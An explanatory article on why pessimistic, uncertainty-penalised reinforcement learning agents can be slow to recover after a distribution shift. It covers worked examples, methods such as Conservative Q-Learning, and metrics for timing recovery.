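# Conservatism and recovery speed in reinforcement learning after a distribution shift

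## What does it mean for a learning agent to be conservative?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. A conservative, or pessimistic, agent is designed to value uncertain or unfamiliar actions below its average estimate of them. Engineers build agents this way because overestimating a little-tried action can do a great deal of harm. When the environment changes, much of what the agent has learned stops being true, and its uncertainty can rise. The caution that keeps it away from newly dangerous actions may also keep it away from the ones that now work. This may increase its recovery time, meaning the time from the change until performance regains a stated target.

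### A robot and its usual route

Take a small robot that carries parcels from a depot to a hospital. At any moment it is in some state (its position and remaining charge, say), it picks an action (which street to enter), and it receives a reward: points for a delivery, minus a little for every minute on the road. The rule by which it chooses an action in each state is its policy. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the mathematical object behind this picture, a Markov decision process, by its states, its actions, its rewards, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" records an assumption: the present state and action settle those chances, and the earlier history adds nothing. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected discounted return,

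$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

To choose well, the robot needs to estimate the total future reward from taking each action in each state. This is the action's value estimate, or Q-value. Suppose the robot knows two routes to the hospital. The usual one, across a market square, has a Q-value of 6, and a longer ring road has a Q-value of 3. The robot takes the square. If it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it would never find out whether some other street was better, so most agents also explore, which means they sometimes choose an action to gain information. The simplest method is to pick a random action every so often. Another adds a bonus to the value of actions the agent has not tried lately. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university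 exercise sheet, reprints a well-known test of such a bonus from Sutton and Barto's textbook. An agent learns its way through a small maze, and after 1,000 steps the experimenters swap in a maze where a barrier blocks the learned path. The agent with the bonus collected more reward than the same agent without it, both before and after the swap.

Now let the city rearrange the market square. The robot's usual route is still there, perhaps as good as ever and perhaps not.

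### Ignorance and randomness

The robot can be uncertain about the value of crossing the square for two reasons. Pedestrians come and go, and some crossings take longer than others for no reason the robot could ever learn. This randomness in the environment is called aleatoric uncertainty. The robot has also seen too little of the new layout, which causes epistemic uncertainty that more data can reduce. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning to random rewards, random transitions, and the policy's own randomness, which makes the training targets noisy. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also distinguishes the two by whether extra information reduces the uncertainty. The distinction matters for a cautious agent because a penalty on epistemic uncertainty fades as long as the agent keeps collecting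 relevant experience, while a penalty on aleatoric uncertainty would remain however much experience it collected.

Engineers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several value networks separately and measuring how much their estimates differ, which is called ensemble disagreement. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates this with ten networks that have the same design but different random starting weights, all fitted to 60 points in a plane. Such networks give similar values where data are plentiful, but their values scatter where there are too few data to constrain them. The method takes a lot of computation, as *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Disagreement is also only a proxy for uncertainty, and networks that share a design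 and a dataset can agree and all be wrong. A change that leaves the square looking the same may not raise their disagreement at all until new trips enter the data.

### The penalised score

The simplest conservative agent subtracts the disagreement from the average estimate:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \text{mean}\,Q(s,a) - \lambda\cdot\text{standard deviation of }Q(s,a).$$

λ is the penalty strength, which papers also write as α or β. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this form under its statistical name, a lower confidence bound, and *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) trains the policy to maximise such a bound. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) writes the expression with a plus sign, so a positive λ gives an uncertainty bonus, which produces optimistic exploration, and a negative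 λ gives a penalty, which produces pessimism. Instead of subtracting a penalty, some agents use a reciprocal penalty, which shrinks the score by a factor that falls as uncertainty grows.

Suppose the robot has three value networks, and before the works their estimates for the square are 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 6. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of estimates, is √(8/2) = 2. At λ = 1 the square scores 6 − 2 = 4. The ring road scores 3, because all three networks give it a value of 3, so the robot prefers the square. After the works the robot makes a few trips with mixed results, and the estimates for the square spread to 0, 6 and 12. The mean is still 6, but the standard deviation is now √(72/2) = 6. The square's score falls to 6 − 6 = 0, and the robot takes the ring road.

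| Action | Estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, before the works | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Square, after the works | 0, 6, 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ring road | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Before the works, the robot chooses the square for any λ below 1.5. Afterwards it does so only for λ below 0.5, so at λ = 1 it switches away from the square. The robot cannot tell from its three estimates whether this switch is a mistake, because they are compatible with a crossing being worth either 6 or 0. If a crossing is still worth 6, the robot gives up 3 points on every trip and prevents no harm. This is over-caution, which means conservatism that loses more reward than it protects. If a crossing is now worth 0, the penalty saves 3 points a trip.

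### Why build in pessimism at all?

Ranking actions by their average estimate looks, on the face of it, like the sensible thing to do. The best-developed argument against it concerns an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and cannot gather more. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, begin with any decision in which one maximises an estimate f̂ in place of the true objective f. Let x* be the option that is truly best and x̂ the option with the highest estimate. They prove that

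$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\inf_x\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big)+\sup_x\Big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\Big).$$

The infimum is small if there is at least one good option whose value the estimate does not badly understate. The supremum is small only if the estimate does not overstate any option's value by much. As long as one such good option exists, underestimating the others does little harm, but a single large overestimate can lead the agent to choose a bad option.

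Their illustration has one state and 1,000 actions. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the other 999 give a reward of 1 with probability 0.01. The dataset holds 10,000 trials of the good action and one trial of each of the others. About ten of those single trials will succeed by luck, giving those actions an average reward of 1. The good action will have failed about a hundred times, so its average is slightly lower, and an agent that picks the highest average almost always picks a bad action. A pessimistic agent compares lower bounds on the rewards. If the bounds are computed with Hoeffding's inequality so that all 1,000 hold together with 99% probability, the bound for the good action is only about 0.024 below its average, while the bound for an action with one trial is below zero, so the agent picks the good action. As Buckman and colleagues observe, subtracting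 the same constant from every action would not change the ranking, so the penalty has to be larger for actions that the data cover poorly.

This may seem contrived, as acknowledged in the paper, but an agent in an environment with many states does choose from a very large set of policies, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Few of them are good, and a dataset usually records the behaviour of only a handful.

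The same analysis also shows a drawback of pessimism. For algorithms with an uncertainty penalty of strength α, between 0 and 1, the bound weights the largest uncertainty of any policy by 1 − α and the uncertainty of the good policy one hopes to find by 1 + α. A stronger penalty thus guards against errors that make a policy look better than it is, but makes the agent more likely to pass over good policies that the data cover thinly. The best α generally lies between the extremes. The tests all used environments that did not change. Results on an 8 × 8 gridworld broadly followed the theory. On Freeway, one of four small video games, a simpler pessimistic agent that stayed near the recorded behaviour barely improved on plain imitation, although an agent with no pessimism did almost optimally when the data were moderately exploratory.

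*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that later work sharpened the positive result. The shortfall of a pessimistic agent depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that the best policy visits. Pessimism cannot make up for missing data on those states and actions, but the data need not cover the rest of the environment.

The fixed-dataset argument assumes that the agent cannot check its estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent still acting in its environment can correct an overestimate by trying the action and observing the result. The delivery robot can do this, though it will lose time on a slow trip and may have a collision. The argument therefore applies to a live agent mainly to the extent that trying actions is wasteful or dangerous.

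### Other places for the caution

The score above applies caution at the moment of choice, and an engineer who lowers λ changes the robot's next decision. Other designs put the caution elsewhere. Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, the method of Kumar and colleagues, builds it into the training target. In its best-known form the network minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal B}\hat Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

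Here 𝒟 is the dataset and π̂_β is the behaviour it records. The squared term is ordinary Q-learning, which moves Q(s, a) toward ℬ̂Q̂, the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The remaining terms make the agent conservative. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a soft maximum, so minimising it lowers high action values, while the subtracted average raises the values of actions found in the data. Together they lower the estimates of actions that have high values but rarely appear in the data. The factor α sets the strength of this penalty.

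CQL contains no measure of uncertainty, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents it as the alternative to estimating uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the policy's expected value under the learned Q-function lies below its true value, but the method may still overestimate individual actions that are common in the data. The α that the guarantee requires shrinks as data accumulate. CQL builds its caution into the learned values, so lowering α has no effect until the network trains further. The same is true of ensemble penalties applied during training, as in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

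A robust agent plans for the worst case over a set 𝒫 of possible environments. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

and Grand-Clément treats it as a game against an opponent who picks the transition probabilities. The size of the set now plays the part of λ. The two ideas are close relatives: Buckman and colleagues show that their uncertainty penalty amounts to building such a set from the data and solving for its worst member, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs sets of plausible Q-values from an ensemble. In the robot's case they even coincide, since the lowest of the three estimates is 4 before the works and 0 after, exactly the scores at λ = 1.

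An agent can also be conservative by obeying a safety threshold, which aims to prevent violations, where the agent enters a state or takes an action that the designers have defined as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) contrasts two ways to do this. One maximises reward while keeping a cost, typically an expected cost, under a limit. The other adds a shield, which keeps the agent inside a region that the designers have computed to be safe. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines the two by including a risk budget in the agent's state and using a shield with a learned cost estimate to keep the sampled actions safe in expectation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds an explicit conservative margin to its definition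 of the safe set. Under a penalty for uncertainty, an agent can still choose an uncertain action if the reward is high enough, whereas a hard threshold rules out any action that crosses it, regardless of reward.

Finally, "conservative" sometimes describes the size of learning updates. Conservative policy iteration and its descendants TRPO and PPO, two widely used training algorithms, keep each new policy close to the previous one so that performance doesn't drop as learning proceeds. They do this without estimating which actions are uncertain, and the constraint slows movement toward both good and bad actions.

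### When has the environment changed?

Kumar and colleagues use "distributional shift" to mean the mismatch between the policy that collected the data and the policy that the agent learns. This mismatch can occur even if the environment stays the same. For example, if the robot trained on the logs of drivers who never used a certain alley, its estimates for that alley will be poor. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for a change in what generates the agent's experience, and class the coverage gap between a dataset and a learned policy as a consequence of learning. Ensemble disagreement can be high in both situations, so it does not by itself distinguish them.

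Their definition starts from a single step of interaction, with state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

A distribution shift has occurred when this joint distribution differs before and after for the same policy parameters. At least one of five components must then have changed:

- the initial state: the depot moves, and trips start from somewhere else;
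- the observation mechanism: a scratched lens makes the same square look different;
- the policy implementation: engineers compress the network for a cheaper chip, and the same learned parameters yield different actions;
- the dynamics: new paving makes the wheels slip, so the same turn ends in a different place;
- the reward: the hospital starts to deduct points for late parcels.

A shift occurs only when the rules governing the environment change. If obstacles advance one cell per step under a fixed rule, their movement is part of the existing environment and is not a shift. The rules may change between training and deployment, during interaction, or both.

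Some shifts are invisible at first. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent with an accurate camera that starts 70% of its episodes on the left-hand side. The shift cuts that share to 30% and also flips the camera's image, so that right looks like left. The agent still sees "left" at 70% of its starts, although two components have changed. An ensemble that receives only the camera's images should disagree no more than before, so a penalty on its disagreement stays small until the agent moves and the images move the wrong way.

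In their gridworld experiments, the ranking of three standard algorithms depended on which component changed, and none of the earlier studies they selected had tested a shift in observation or in policy implementation. Quick recovery from new paving is thus weak evidence about recovery from a new pay scheme. The guarantees of pessimism are similarly local, since the CQL bound holds only for the environment that produced the data. After the city rebuilds the square, an old lower bound on the value of crossing it may be far below the true value, or above it.

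## Why can a penalty on uncertainty delay recovery?

Once the delivery robot switches to the ring road, it no longer crosses the market square and learns nothing more about it. Its estimates for a crossing stay as far apart as before, so the penalty does not shrink and the square keeps scoring below the ring road. If the square is still the better route, the robot loses reward on every trip and has no way of finding out.

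### The avoidance loop

When the environment shifts, the agent becomes less certain about some actions. The penalty lowers those actions' scores, so the agent chooses others. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty should shrink with experience, but the agent observes the results only of actions it takes, so it gets no data to correct its estimates for the ones it avoids. Its uncertainty about them stays high, and the same penalty applies at the next choice.

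The penalty does not always keep the robot away from the square. The robot can still cross it through random exploration, or because trouble on the ring road lowers that route's score below the square's. With a neural network, the estimates for the square can also change without a crossing, because training on ring-road trips changes weights that those estimates share. The new estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

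Part of this loop appears even in environments that never change. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, call it "pessimistic underexploration". They examine Soft Actor-Critic and TD3, two widely used algorithms that train a pair of value networks and keep the lower of the two estimates. For two numbers, the minimum equals the mean minus the population standard deviation, so taking the lower estimate is equivalent to applying the uncertainty penalty with λ = 1. The policy concentrates its actions around the highest point of this lower bound. If that peak is an error, the agent samples too narrowly to discover it. An inflated upper bound tends to be corrected, because the agent tries the overvalued action and the resulting data lower its value.

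The paper's direct evidence for the problem is limited. It plots the lower bound at six randomly sampled states from training runs on a simulated four-legged robot, and only one shows the problem. The performance results are more informative. The paper's algorithm explores with an upper bound but trains its policy on a lower one. On a simulated humanoid, it scored 5,033 ± 147, against 4,586 ± 117 for Soft Actor-Critic, even though its policy updates used a lower bound 2.54 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1 for Soft Actor-Critic. This suggests that pessimism hurts performance when it determines what the agent tries, and much less when it only affects what the agent learns from the data.

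Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, find a similar weakness in bandit problems, which have one state and several actions, or "arms", with unknown average rewards. An agent that picks the arm with the highest lower bound on its average reward does well over short horizons, but explores too little when the good arms are rare in its initial data. Their method keeps each arm's lower bound at the highest value it has reached, which is valid as long as the rewards stay the same. If a shift made the arm the agent usually picks worse, that arm's bound would not fall, and the agent could go on choosing it indefinitely.

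### A worked example

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions. A shift has cut the value of its usual action to 0.4, and the agent already knows this precisely. The alternative has an estimated mean of 0.6. Its individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so after n trials the standard error of the estimate is 1/√n. The agent chooses the alternative only when

$$0.6-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt n}>0.4,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n>25\lambda^2.$$

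With no penalty, the agent switches immediately. At λ = 1 it needs more than 25 trials of the alternative first, and at λ = 2 more than 100. If exploration tries the alternative on 2.5% of steps, that takes about 1,000 steps at λ = 1 and 4,000 at λ = 2. The agent loses 0.2 in reward on nearly every one of those steps, for a total of about 195 at λ = 1 and 780 at λ = 2. Without exploration, the number of trials n never grows, and the agent may never switch.

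More generally, let Δ be the alternative's advantage, σ the standard deviation of its rewards and p the share of steps on which exploration tries it. The delay is then roughly

$$T\approx\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{p\,\Delta^2}.$$

Halving the advantage quadruples the delay and doubles the total reward lost, so an agent can lose more reward by missing a small improvement for a long time than by missing a large one briefly. Spreading the same 2.5% of exploratory steps evenly over ten unfamiliar actions would also make the delay ten times as long, because each action would get a tenth of the trials.

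The calculation takes a good deal for granted. It treats the agent's uncertainty as an accurate standard error, gives the alternative no useful trials from before the shift, and supposes that nothing changes again. Above all, it keeps the estimated mean at 0.6 throughout. A real average moves about: after 25 trials its standard error is 0.2, as large as the advantage itself. If rewards are normally distributed with a true mean of 0.6, the chance that the alternative's score exceeds 0.4 after n exploratory trials is

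$$\Phi(0.2\sqrt n-\lambda),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At λ = 1 this is about 27% after four trials, 50% after 25 and 84% after 100. The figure of 1,000 steps is therefore only a rough guide. Some agents get a lucky run and switch early, while others get poor results and wait far longer.

### The hot stove effect

If bad luck makes an agent underrate the alternative, it can keep that mistaken estimate for a long time, because it explores the alternative on only one step in forty. If good luck makes it overrate the alternative, it switches, collects data on every step and soon corrects the error.

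Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They argued that apparent risk aversion and resistance to change in people and organisations can come simply from repeating what has worked. This repetition biases a learner against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or novel ones. Slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias but makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

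A learner can underestimate an option even if it only samples it less often after poor results, without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average was positive but only once more if it was negative. The rewards are normal with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative. This happens because fewer trials follow a bad start, so the early results keep more weight in the final average. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 0.17 after ten more trials, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −0.67 after one more. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows. A Bayesian learner, which weighs its evidence correctly, has no bias on average, but with normal rewards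 and a normal prior, more than half of such learners still end up with a belief below the prior mean.

None of this requires a penalty. We can apply Denrell's formula to the worked example to see what a penalty adds. The agent tries the alternative twice. If the alternative's score then exceeds 0.4, the agent tries it ten more times; otherwise, the agent tries it only once more.

| λ | Share of agents that make only one more trial | Expected final average (true mean 0.6) |
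|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.57 |

A stronger penalty makes avoidance much more common, but the average estimate becomes more accurate. At λ = 2, almost every agent avoids the action regardless of its first results, so luck has little influence on how much data it collects. The hot stove effect preserves an estimate that is too low, whereas a strong penalty can keep an agent away from a good action even when its estimate is right. Removing the penalty would end that second kind of avoidance but not the hot stove effect.

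### Returning to familiar states

The penalty in these examples applies to actions, but some methods extend it to whole regions of the environment. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, present PessORL, which adds a term to the training objective of Conservative Q-Learning:

$$\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\phi}}[V(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}[V(s)]\Big).$$

V(s) is the estimated value of a state, 𝒟 is the dataset, and the distribution d^φ gives more weight to states where the predictions of an ensemble of dynamics models differ. Minimising the term lowers the values of unfamiliar states and raises those of states in the data. An agent in an unfamiliar state should then return to states it has visited before.

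This worked well in two mazes. The training data held about 1,000 expert trajectories, all from one starting point to one goal, and in the tests the agent started at random points. PessORL scored higher than every other method in the comparison. The change in starting states counts as a distribution shift under the previous section's definition, but the walls and the goal had not moved. Returning to the familiar corridor was therefore the right response, because it still led to the goal.

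If a barrier then closes that corridor, the agent will still head for the blocked route, because its values reflect where the old data came from. If it continues to learn, repeated failures at the barrier will lower the route's values, but the unexplored detour will still have the low values it received in training. The agent may then spend a long time moving between familiar places that are now dead ends. Even without such a change, PessORL scored 71 on expert data for a simulated running robot, against 94 for plain imitation. Li and colleagues attribute its weak results on this kind of data to overly conservative value estimates.

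### Slow recovery without a penalty

Recovery can be slow for reasons other than too much caution. Some changes do not affect what the agent observes, so neither its uncertainty nor the penalty rises. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) defines a change as "dormant" under the current policy exactly when that policy produces the same distribution of trajectories before and after the change. For example, a robot arm may have a weakened joint that its present task never uses. However long the agent keeps the same policy, its experience contains no information about the fault, and only a deliberate test can reveal it. Pessimism can make this worse indirectly, since an agent that confines itself to fewer actions leaves more of the environment untested.

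Bandit research shows that agents with no penalty on uncertainty can also be slow to recover. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) describes a problem with ten arms and two periods of 5,000 steps, in which playing the first arm in the second period gives no sign of the change. An agent without forced exploration did about as badly as ordinary Thompson sampling, which picks arms by sampling from its beliefs about their values, while a version with forced exploration did better. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) points out that good algorithms for unchanging problems, including optimistic ones that choose by an upper confidence bound, try inferior arms at only a logarithmic rate. This is efficient while those arms stay inferior, but it leaves very few trials to detect an improvement after a change.

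The loop can also fail to start because the ensemble's uncertainty estimate does not reflect a change that is present in the data. In *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2019) observe that the value functions of bootstrapped DQN, an exploration method built on an ensemble, tend to coincide once the agent has mastered a fixed task. When they do, the uncertainty estimate has vanished by the time the environment changes. The paper also describes a different vicious cycle, which does not require pessimism, where poor exploration produces poor updates to the settings that control exploration, so the agent cannot adapt.

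*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such agreement in models trained across many tasks to make predictions from a few examples. Suppose the evidence doesn't settle whether an outcome has a low probability or an equally high one. To represent this ignorance faithfully, half of an ensemble's members would have to predict each. But training leads every member to the same prediction between the two, so their disagreement falls to zero while the ignorance remains. The paper also shows that, in a linear model, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct Bayesian variance, where α is the spread of the members' random starting weights and τ is the spread of the prior. In the worked example, an α twice as large as τ would double the penalty and quadruple the number of trials needed, although the agent would be no more ignorant.

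*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained networks kept agreeing when their inputs shifted and their errors grew. The networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and the ensemble improved on a single network's log-likelihood score by less than 3%. This was a supervised learning experiment, with no actions to avoid, so it is evidence only about whether disagreement rises after a shift. If disagreement doesn't rise, the penalty stays small, and lowering λ would do little to speed up recovery.

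An agent may also detect a change and still be slow to give up what it believed. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, simulated this with 100 propositions. For the first 500 steps the evidence supported each proposition 80% of the time, and from step 501 only 20% of the time. For each proposition the agent kept a count a of supporting evidence and a count b of contrary evidence, and multiplied both by a forgetting factor of 0.999 before adding anything new. It measured its uncertainty by the variance

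$$\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}.$$

One agent always asked about the proposition with the highest variance, and another asked at random. The uncertainty-seeking agent had the lower error before the shift, but just afterwards its error jumped above the random agent's and stayed there for some time. In the test where a few propositions came up far more often than the rest, its error fell below the random agent's again at around step 900. For the test with uniform access, the paper describes the lag but doesn't mention the error falling back below the random agent's.

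Chong and colleagues attribute the lag to the agent's accumulated confidence in its old beliefs. They add that the agent concentrated its questions on propositions whose estimates were passing through 0.5, while the random agent spread its questions more widely. The uncertainty-seeking agent receives no reward or penalty, and the experiment measures the error in its beliefs. Its lag therefore illustrates delay from confident old beliefs and is not evidence for the avoidance loop.

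A companion test, in which every agent asked at random, is harder to interpret. An agent with a forgetting factor of 0.95 adapted quickly but never became very accurate, while one with a factor of 0.999 adapted even more slowly than an agent that never forgot. Chong and colleagues attribute this slower adaptation to the 0.999 agent's longer memory, about 1,000 steps against the 500 accumulated by the agent that never forgot. But the 0.999 agent's memory reaches 1,000 steps only eventually. Under their update rule, its first 500 observations carry a total weight of about 394, against 500 for the agent that never forgot. The 0.999 agent had less to unlearn, so its slower recovery must have some other cause.

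Confidence in old beliefs can delay recovery as much as the penalty does. The worked example assumed that the agent already knew its usual action had fallen to 0.4. Suppose instead that the action had earned an average of 0.8 over 1,000 trials before the shift, and that the agent keeps a plain average of all its rewards. Even with no penalty, the agent would need about 1,000 more trials at 0.4 to bring that average down to 0.6 and switch. At λ = 1, the switch takes more than 3,000 steps, because the old estimate has to fall below the alternative's penalised score. A lower learning rate would slow that fall, and the switch would take longer still if offline training had pushed the alternative's value too low. *GB-DQN* (2025) adds that older members of an ensemble may encode outdated transition models, which can also make the ensemble's average lag behind the change.

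Two agents that each take 1,000 steps to recover may thus need different remedies. If the penalty is causing the delay, the agent will have tried the alternative only a few times and its estimates of it will disagree widely. Lowering the penalty weight λ should then shorten the delay. Lowering λ changes little if old beliefs are the cause, and the agent needs to forget faster instead.

Few experiments vary the environment in a way that could separate these causes. *RE-SAC* (2026) compares eight algorithms on simulated robots whose gravity changes every 20,000 steps to between a thousandth and a thousand times its normal strength. Several of the algorithms take pessimistic estimates from ensembles. The RE-SAC algorithm did better than the others in the hardest quarter of conditions on the four-legged robot, but no algorithm was best everywhere. The algorithms differ in much more than their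 penalties. The scores are also final returns after 8 million steps of training, so an agent that recovered within 1,000 steps of each change could finish with the same score as one that needed 15,000.

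## How are recovery speed and over-caution measured?

To measure recovery speed, an experimenter has to track performance from the moment of the shift, because the final return does not show how long recovery took. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey agents that adapt by reading their own recent history, without changing their trained weights. They argue that average return is not enough to establish adaptation in a changing environment, and ask researchers to report performance over the agent's lifetime, recovery after each shift, and regret.

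Over-caution is harder to measure than recovery speed because it depends on the rewards the agent gave up by avoiding some actions, and the agent's own record doesn't contain those rewards.

### Timing a recovery

Wibowo and colleagues first convert performance to a scale from 0 to 1. If M_t is the return or success rate at episode t, and M_low and M_high are bounds fixed in advance for the task, then

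$$Z_t=\frac{M_t-M_{\text{low}}}{M_{\text{high}}-M_{\text{low}}}.$$

They average Z over a window before the shift (Z_pre) and over a window of H_post episodes after it (Z_post). Their other measurements describe the shape of the curve:

- immediate shift impact, Δ_shift: the change from the last observation before the shift to the first one after it, before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions;
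- minimum performance, Z_min: the lowest point in the window after the shift;
- endpoint performance, Z_end: the last value in that window;
- recovery gain, Δ_rec = Z_end − Z_min;
- recovery time, T_rec: the time from the shift until performance reaches a target Z_rec, counting only a crossing at or after the minimum.

Suppose a shift comes at episode 1,000, performance reaches its minimum at episode 1,040, and the agent regains the target at episode 1,300. The recovery time is 300 episodes, because counting starts at the shift, not at the minimum. If performance never falls below its earlier average, or never falls below the target, the recovery time is 0.

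Suppose the window is 500 episodes long and the agent has not reached the target by episode 1,500. Wibowo and colleagues then record a recovery time of 500. Statisticians call this observation censored because the true delay is longer than 500 episodes and may be infinite. Averages that include censored runs understate the delay and can hide large differences. An agent that recovers after 300 episodes in every run has the same mean as one that recovers after 100 episodes in half its runs and never recovers in the other half, because the failed runs are recorded as 500. Reporting the share of runs that have recovered by each episode would distinguish the two agents.

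### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues combine these measurements into one number. They first take a weighted average of performance before and after the shift. If g = 1 − Z_post is the distance between the later average and a perfect score, then

$$Z_{\text{final}}=\frac{Z_{\text{post}}+g\,Z_{\text{pre}}}{1+g},$$

so the earlier performance counts for more when the later performance is poor.

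The shift adaptation score is then

$$\text{SAS}=\frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

The score is a ratio between 0 and 1. Its numerator rewards good performance across the window and at the window's end. Its denominator penalises slow recovery, more heavily if performance is still poor at the end. The score excludes the immediate impact of the shift, which the framework reports separately.

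Take the agent that recovered in 300 episodes, with a window of 500. Let its average performance be 0.90 before the shift and 0.70 after it, with a minimum of 0.30 and an endpoint of 0.90. Then g is 0.3, Z_final is (0.70 + 0.3 × 0.90)/1.3 ≈ 0.746, and

$$\text{SAS}=\frac{\sqrt{0.746\times0.90}}{1+0.6\times0.4\times0.1}\approx\frac{0.819}{1.024}\approx0.80.$$

With the other numbers held fixed, a recovery time of 100 would give a score of 0.81 and a recovery time of 500 would give 0.79. The explicit time penalty is therefore almost negligible for an agent that ends well, although slow recovery normally also reduces the score by lowering Z_post. Oddly, a smaller collapse can lower the score too. If the minimum had been 0.60 instead of 0.30, with the same averages, the score would have fallen slightly, to 0.79, because the agent would have had less to regain and so a smaller recovery gain. Wibowo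 and colleagues recommend reading the score beside its components, which is safer than reading it alone.

### Three algorithms in a gridworld

Wibowo and colleagues tested the framework on three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns Q-values from stored experience, and A2C and PPO, which learn a policy from fresh experience. The agent had to reach a goal on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and saw only the cells around it. After episode 250 of 400, the researchers changed one component and let learning continue. They moved the starting positions from the bottom side to the right side, set the obstacles moving, displaced the agent's view by one cell in each direction, rounded the numbers from which the agent chose its actions, or changed the rewards. They measured performance as the success rate over the preceding 50 episodes, with a target of 0.90 and a window covering the remaining 150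 episodes.

The table gives the mean score over five runs, with the mean recovery time in episodes in brackets.

| Component changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation mechanism | 0.530 (127.6) | 0.578 (123.2) | 0.733 (86.6) |
| Dynamics | 0.837 (91.0) | 0.446 (90.0) | 0.386 (83.6) |
| Initial state | 0.449 (131.2) | 0.716 (120.4) | 0.569 (87.6) |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 (68.2) | 0.736 (60.0) | 0.777 (30.0) |
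| Reward | 0.657 (90.0) | 0.605 (78.4) | 0.544 (90.0) |

DQN scored highest and PPO lowest when the obstacles began to move. PPO scored highest and DQN lowest when the view was displaced. A2C scored highest only when the starting positions changed. Scores varied widely between runs, and several gaps between algorithms are small compared with that variation, but the gaps between DQN and PPO in the first two conditions are large.

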